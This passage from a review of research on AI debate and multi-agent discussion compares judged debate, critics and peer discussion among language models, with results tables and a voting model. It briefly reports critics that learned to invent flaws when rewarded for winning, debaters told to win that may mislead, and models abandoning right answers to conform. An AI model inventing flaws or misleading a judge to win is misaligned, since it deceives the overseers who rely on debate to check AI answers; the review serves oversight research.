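Accuracy in this artificial setting therefore measures the incentive directly, and debate nearly doubled it. The calculation treats assigned wrong answers as if they were a system's own mistakes, which may be harder to spot. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer itself. They suggest that such questions are harder than average.

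Checking a lone adviser's claims round by round may also make the adviser safer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in Michael's consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The paper analyses conversations in which a person checks a single model's claims in each round. Its guarantees depend on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

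### When a critic can choose its side

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did not assign the debaters answers to defend. A model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the judge heard only the solver.

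They measured the judges with macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves every solution scores badly on this measure, even when most of them are right.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
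| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

Simplifying the judge's instructions reduced the larger Qwen models' gain to 7.3 points, because it improved the judge's performance when it had no critic.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed from the successful pairings, the judge had usually worked through the solution itself, with or without a critic. By contrast, the gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

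Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from a single independent critique, which takes less computation than a full debate. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening message gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the whole debate. Extra text alone does not explain the gain, because hearing a second solver defend its own separate solution did not produce a similar improvement on the programming problems.

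In those pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own. If the critic could be trusted, a developer could have done about as well by asking the critic alone. These critics had no incentive to mislead, unlike the critics that learned to invent flaws when training rewarded them for winning. The experiment shows that judges can make use of a better-informed critic, but it doesn't test whether they would catch a dishonest one.

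### Do the results fit together?

Much of the evidence fits the view that debate helps when it gives the judge a reason that she did not have and can check. Khan's judges could not see the story but could rely on verified quotations. A programming critic can name an input that makes the code fail, and the judge can work through that input. Debate adds little when the judge already sees everything and is about as good as the debaters at finding errors. For example, replacing the judge of the larger Qwen models with a copy of the 122B model cut the benefit of the critic from 14.0 points to 3.3.

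Starting accuracy also explains some of the apparent difference between people and AI judges. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude and people gave up the same share of their right answers after debate, 10.5% (17 of 162 for Claude and 4 of 38 for people). Claude corrected a smaller share of its errors (18% against 35%), but it had far more right answers to lose. If people had started at 85% accuracy and switched answers at the same rates, their accuracy would also have fallen, by about four points.

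Other results fit less well. GPT-5.2 started as high as Claude and improved. Very weak judges, such as the small Gemma models, often did worse after debate, perhaps because they could not follow the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are moderately more capable than the judge. But they also think people were probably further behind the debaters than the AI judges were, and people still benefited. They call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the capability gap directly.

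No experiment has separately varied what the judge can see, how skilled she is and how carefully she checks. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking were both present in three pairings and both absent in two, so their effects can't be separated. The researchers propose measuring both before using debate on a new task. Successful predictions on new pairings would be much better evidence than an explanation fitted to only these five.

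## Do AI models correct one another when they discuss as equals?

Judged debate depends on a judge who can tell good arguments from bad ones. Peer discussion has no judge, and none of the models is assigned a side or rewarded for winning. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues reported that it made language models more accurate at arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning, and many later studies follow their procedure:

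1. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. Each model receives the others' responses along with its own. A prompt asks it to treat their reasoning as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The models repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, usually two or three.
4. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

The hope is that each model will notice mistakes that the others missed.

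### Hearing others or thinking again?

In a three-round discussion, each model has two chances to reconsider its answer, so a fair test needs a baseline without dialogue that uses at least as much computation. The baseline can take a vote among the models' separate answers, or it can have each model revise its own answer alone, which researchers call reflection or self-correction.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, show how much the comparison matters. They had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, answer hard questions over three rounds and then vote. The conditions differed in what the copies read before revising:

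| Condition | Arithmetic problems | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, no revision | 25.6% | 57.3% |
| Ten copies reading one another's answers | 58.8% | 60.7% |
| Ten copies reading only their own answers | 61.0% | 66.7% |
| Ten copies reading solutions to unrelated problems | 63.2% | 65.0% |

Discussion more than doubled accuracy on the arithmetic problems compared with a single unrevised answer. But the copies of the model did better than in discussion when they revised their answers alone, and also when they read solutions to unrelated problems. The researchers acknowledge that those solutions may have contained useful arithmetic, but it is hard to attribute the improvement from discussion to the exchange of relevant reasons.

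Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as revising alone, across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, because each copy had to read the answers of nine others. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally accurate. With Ministral-3-8B, discussion scored 20.7% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 48.3% for revising alone. That gap probably overstates the harm, because reading the others' answers made this model write longer responses, and a word limit often cut it off before it reached an answer.

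How researchers extract the final answers can reverse a result. In *Debate or Vote*, Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of school mathematics problems. When they extracted answers as Du's team had, discussion scored 75.3% and a vote on the first answers scored 67.0%. When they told the copies to state their final answer in a fixed format, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The older method had marked many correct answers wrong because the software failed to find them.

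Across seven tests, the vote averaged 76.9% and the best of nine forms of discussion averaged 73.8%. With three copies of GPT-4, a much more capable model, the two methods scored within about 1.5 points of each other on all four tests.

### Why talking may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent's beliefs work like an urn of balls. Suppose three identical agents each have an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. Each agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. All three then hear every answer, including their own, and each adds one matching ball to its urn for every answer it hears.

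The third column of the table shows each agent's chance of being right in the next round. In the last column, agents add two balls for every right answer they hear, as they might if right answers came with better reasons.

| Right answers heard | How often this happens | Chance of being right next | Chance if right answers count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 6/13 = 46.2% | 6/13 = 46.2% |
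| 1 | 28.8% | 7/13 = 53.8% | 8/14 = 57.1% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8/13 = 61.5% | 10/15 = 66.7% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 9/13 = 69.2% | 12/16 = 75.0% |
| Average | | 60.0% | 64.4% |

When every answer counts equally, some discussions lead the agents towards the truth and others lead them away, but their average accuracy stays at exactly 60% however many rounds they hold. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. By Condorcet's reasoning, a majority vote would be right 64.8% of the time on the first answers and 64.6% of the time after one round of discussion, so the whole gain over 60% comes from the vote.

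The result assumes that the agents start with the same beliefs and all hear one another. If their starting beliefs differ but they all hear one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly, the group's average belief still stays the same. The average would become more accurate if agents who were right held their beliefs more firmly, much as groups of people improve their estimates when the more accurate members revise less.

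The theorem's most important assumption is that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. This is clearly false of people solving logic problems, who often switched to right answers after reading an argument and never to wrong ones. The theorem therefore shows that discussion improves the average agent only if something gives right answers an advantage, not that discussion is useless. Whether AI models recognise better reasons has to be tested by experiment.

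Choi and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual copies in each round. On several tests, accuracy hardly changed, as the theorem predicts. But Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds, and Llama's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first and second rounds. The neutral urn is a useful starting point, but real discussions can raise or lower accuracy.

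### Escaping a wrong majority

Right answers should have a large advantage when models discuss logic puzzles, because one model can point to a contradiction and the others can check it. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The solver works out each character's role from what the characters say about one another. The models in each team first solved the puzzle separately, then discussed the characters one at a time. Each model could revise its answer after each discussion.

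Teams solved 17.3% of puzzles with four characters before discussion and 69.3% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. These gains are large, but they compare the final answers with the models' first answers, not with what the models could have achieved by going through the characters again alone. Given the arithmetic results, we can't assume that the models needed discussion to improve.

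Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model ended up with the right role for a character after starting in a majority that was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of its teams. All the models kept the right role at least 97% of the time when they started in a correct majority.

The stronger models therefore did not simply follow the majority, although they still stayed wrong about two-thirds of the time when most of the team shared their mistake. The weaker model nearly always stayed wrong in such cases, perhaps because it deferred to the others or could not follow the argument for the right answer.

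A team's starting accuracy was the best predictor of its final accuracy. Showing models one another's confidence had no detectable effect, and neither did a second pass through the puzzle. Other things being equal, teams did better when no role had a clear majority at the start. Early disagreement also helped human groups in hidden-profile tasks, where each member knows only part of the evidence.

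### Losing right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten teams of three, made up of different combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion:

| Type of question | Teams that improved | Teams that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0 | 10 |
| Academic knowledge | 3 | 7 |
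| School mathematics | 6 | 4 |

Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, but some were large. The accuracy of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on academic questions. The largest gain was 5.6 points.

The pattern fits the idea that discussion works better when members can demonstrate the right answer. In one common-sense question, models must choose what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, from options that include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". A model that picks the right option can't prove it is right, whereas a mistake in arithmetic is much easier to point out.

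Among the models that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models were most likely to give up a right answer when no other model agreed with it. This looks like conformity, but a model in that position has also read two explanations of why it is wrong, so it is hard to tell whether it was swayed by the number of models that disagreed or by their arguments. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this didn't reduce the number of right answers lost.

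### More agreement, little more accuracy

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) set out to separate the effect of hearing others from the effect of thinking longer. They assembled MAD Bench (MAD stands for multi-agent debate), a set of 2,400 questions. A third are about knowledge and reasoning, a third about values and moral judgement, and the rest about safety, such as when to refuse a request.

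Some of the moral questions have a reference answer, including one on whether a student should submit a classmate's essay as her own if nobody would find out. Others have none, such as whether a school should separate pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the top and bottom groups. An AI model wrote some of the reference answers, and the researchers don't report that people checked them independently, so a "wrong" answer is only one where the group disagreed with the reference.

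Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds. In the reflection condition, the copies went through the same rounds without seeing one another's responses. The researchers tested three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters:

| Effect of discussion | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy from a vote on first answers (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.2 |
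| Unanimous wrong answers compared with reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

If the researchers had counted unreadable answers as wrong, the gain in accuracy would have appeared to be about three points, because most of the unreadable answers came in the first round.

The moral questions followed the same pattern. Llama's accuracy on them rose from 85.5% to 86.0%, while its unanimous wrong answers rose from 5.4% with reflection to 12.8% with discussion. Qwen's accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.6%, and its unanimous wrong answers from 6.1% to 9.7%. Discussion also made Qwen's copies unanimous far more often on moral trade-offs, but these had no reference answer, so the added agreement can't count as correction. In the earlier experiment on everyday disputes, the verdict that models agreed on could depend on which model spoke first.

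Unanimous errors matter even if overall accuracy does not fall, because a user who sees a dissenting answer has reason to suspect a mistake. After discussion, about nine in ten of the Qwen groups that failed to reach the right answer were unanimous. When the initial majority was wrong, all three copies agreed with it after discussion 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. After reflection, they did so 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

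### Deciding before reasoning

Batra and colleagues also tested when the copies settled on their answers. They reran cases in which a copy had changed its answer after reading the others' messages, this time forcing it to answer before writing any reasoning. For Qwen, the forced answer already matched the eventual one in 65.4% of these cases, compared with 22.3% when a copy changed its answer during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

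In many cases, then, a copy probably did not reach its new answer through the explanation it wrote, so a transcript is a poor guide to why a model changed its answer. Haidt argues that people make moral judgements in a similar way, judging first and looking for reasons afterwards.

When the researchers showed Qwen either the other copies' answers alone or their reasoning alone, the reasoning had about twice as much influence, which suggests that the copies did not ignore reasons. A copy may be persuaded by an argument as it reads it and write its own version later. But the experiment did not show that good arguments persuaded Qwen more than bad ones, which is what correction requires.

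All three models also gave the same text more weight when the researchers labelled it as the model's own earlier response. Another agent influenced them more when it was described as having a strong track record than when it was described as a professor.

### How many opinions are left?

Three matching answers are weaker evidence if the models tend to be right and wrong together. If *r* is the correlation between agents' correctness, a group of *n* agents is worth this many independent voters:

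effective independent voters = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The formula measures how much correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. Three agents are equivalent to three independent voters if *r* is 0, one and a half if *r* is 0.5, and only one if *r* is 1. With *r* at 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent voters, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than two.

Batra and colleagues calculated how many voters the three copies were worth on questions where the copies had initially disagreed. Depending on the model, they were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after 12 rounds of discussion, and between 1.70 and 2.10 after 12 rounds of reflection.

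A low figure is not bad in itself. When one student persuades her whole group of the right solution to a logic problem, the group also ends up with a single opinion, and a better one. Sharing reasons makes opinions less independent, which is worthwhile if accuracy rises enough. In this experiment, discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Anyone who uses such a group should at least keep the first answers, because they show how far the models agreed before they influenced one another.

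### Is the format to blame?

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the usual debate formats give models the wrong goals, because models told to win may mislead and models trying to agree may drop useful objections. The researchers asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in other AI systems' answers. The paired models tended to miss different mistakes, so always siding with whichever of the two was right would have removed 18% to 77% of the better model's errors.

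To capture some of that benefit, the researchers told the models to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and look for flaws in their own claims, and used software to check the models' quotations. This collaborative format beat competition and consensus-seeking, as well as voting and other single-model methods that used the same amount of text.

This is the best evidence here that a different design could make discussion worthwhile. But a judge made the final decision, so the models were closer to a pair of advisers than a group of equals. The checked quotations may also explain part of the gain, as they probably did in debates about hidden stories. The researchers' mathematical argument assumes that the models' actual goal is to be informative, which researchers can request in a prompt but not guarantee.

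Another common proposal is to mix different models. In experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different small models overturned more wrong majorities than teams of identical ones. In the logic puzzles, diversity brought modest gains when the team already had strong members. But in the teams Wynn and colleagues tested, a weak member often did harm. A simpler way to add variety is to give copies of one model different roles, such as doctor or mathematician. When Choi and colleagues tried this, discussion scored up to 1.8 points higher than voting on medical questions but at least 4.7 points lower on mathematics.

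Models' confidence could help if it were higher when they were right. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison in which weighting votes by confidence worked slightly better than ordinary voting, but only after researchers calibrated the confidence scores. Raw scores can be nearly useless. In the arithmetic discussions run by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies of Qwen reported 97.9% confidence on average but were right 56.1% of the time. The copies that were right were only 2.4 percentage points more confident than those that were wrong.

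A group could also try to protect right answers from being argued away. Choi and colleagues estimated how much this could help by using the answer key to lock in each right answer as soon as a copy gave it. After five rounds, average accuracy was about 83%, compared with 71% in ordinary discussion. They also tried a method that needs no key, letting copies keep any answer that matched the majority. This raised accuracy to about 75%, still slightly below a simple vote, and it protects the majority's wrong answer when a lone dissenter is right.

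Protecting dissenters would help only if the group could identify which ones were likely to be right. Accurate track records might help with this, since models already give them weight. But Batra and colleagues tested only whether descriptions of a track record influence a model, not whether true descriptions make a group more accurate.

### Who is responsible for noticing?

Teams of AI agents also carry out long tasks in which nobody poses a question with a fixed set of answers. An agent has to notice a problem before the team can discuss it, and each might assume that another is checking. The experiments above can't show whether discussion overcomes this, because the researchers always told the models what question to answer.

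A team could make one agent responsible for checking. But the team would then depend on that agent's judgement, and the other agents might become even less likely to catch its mistakes.
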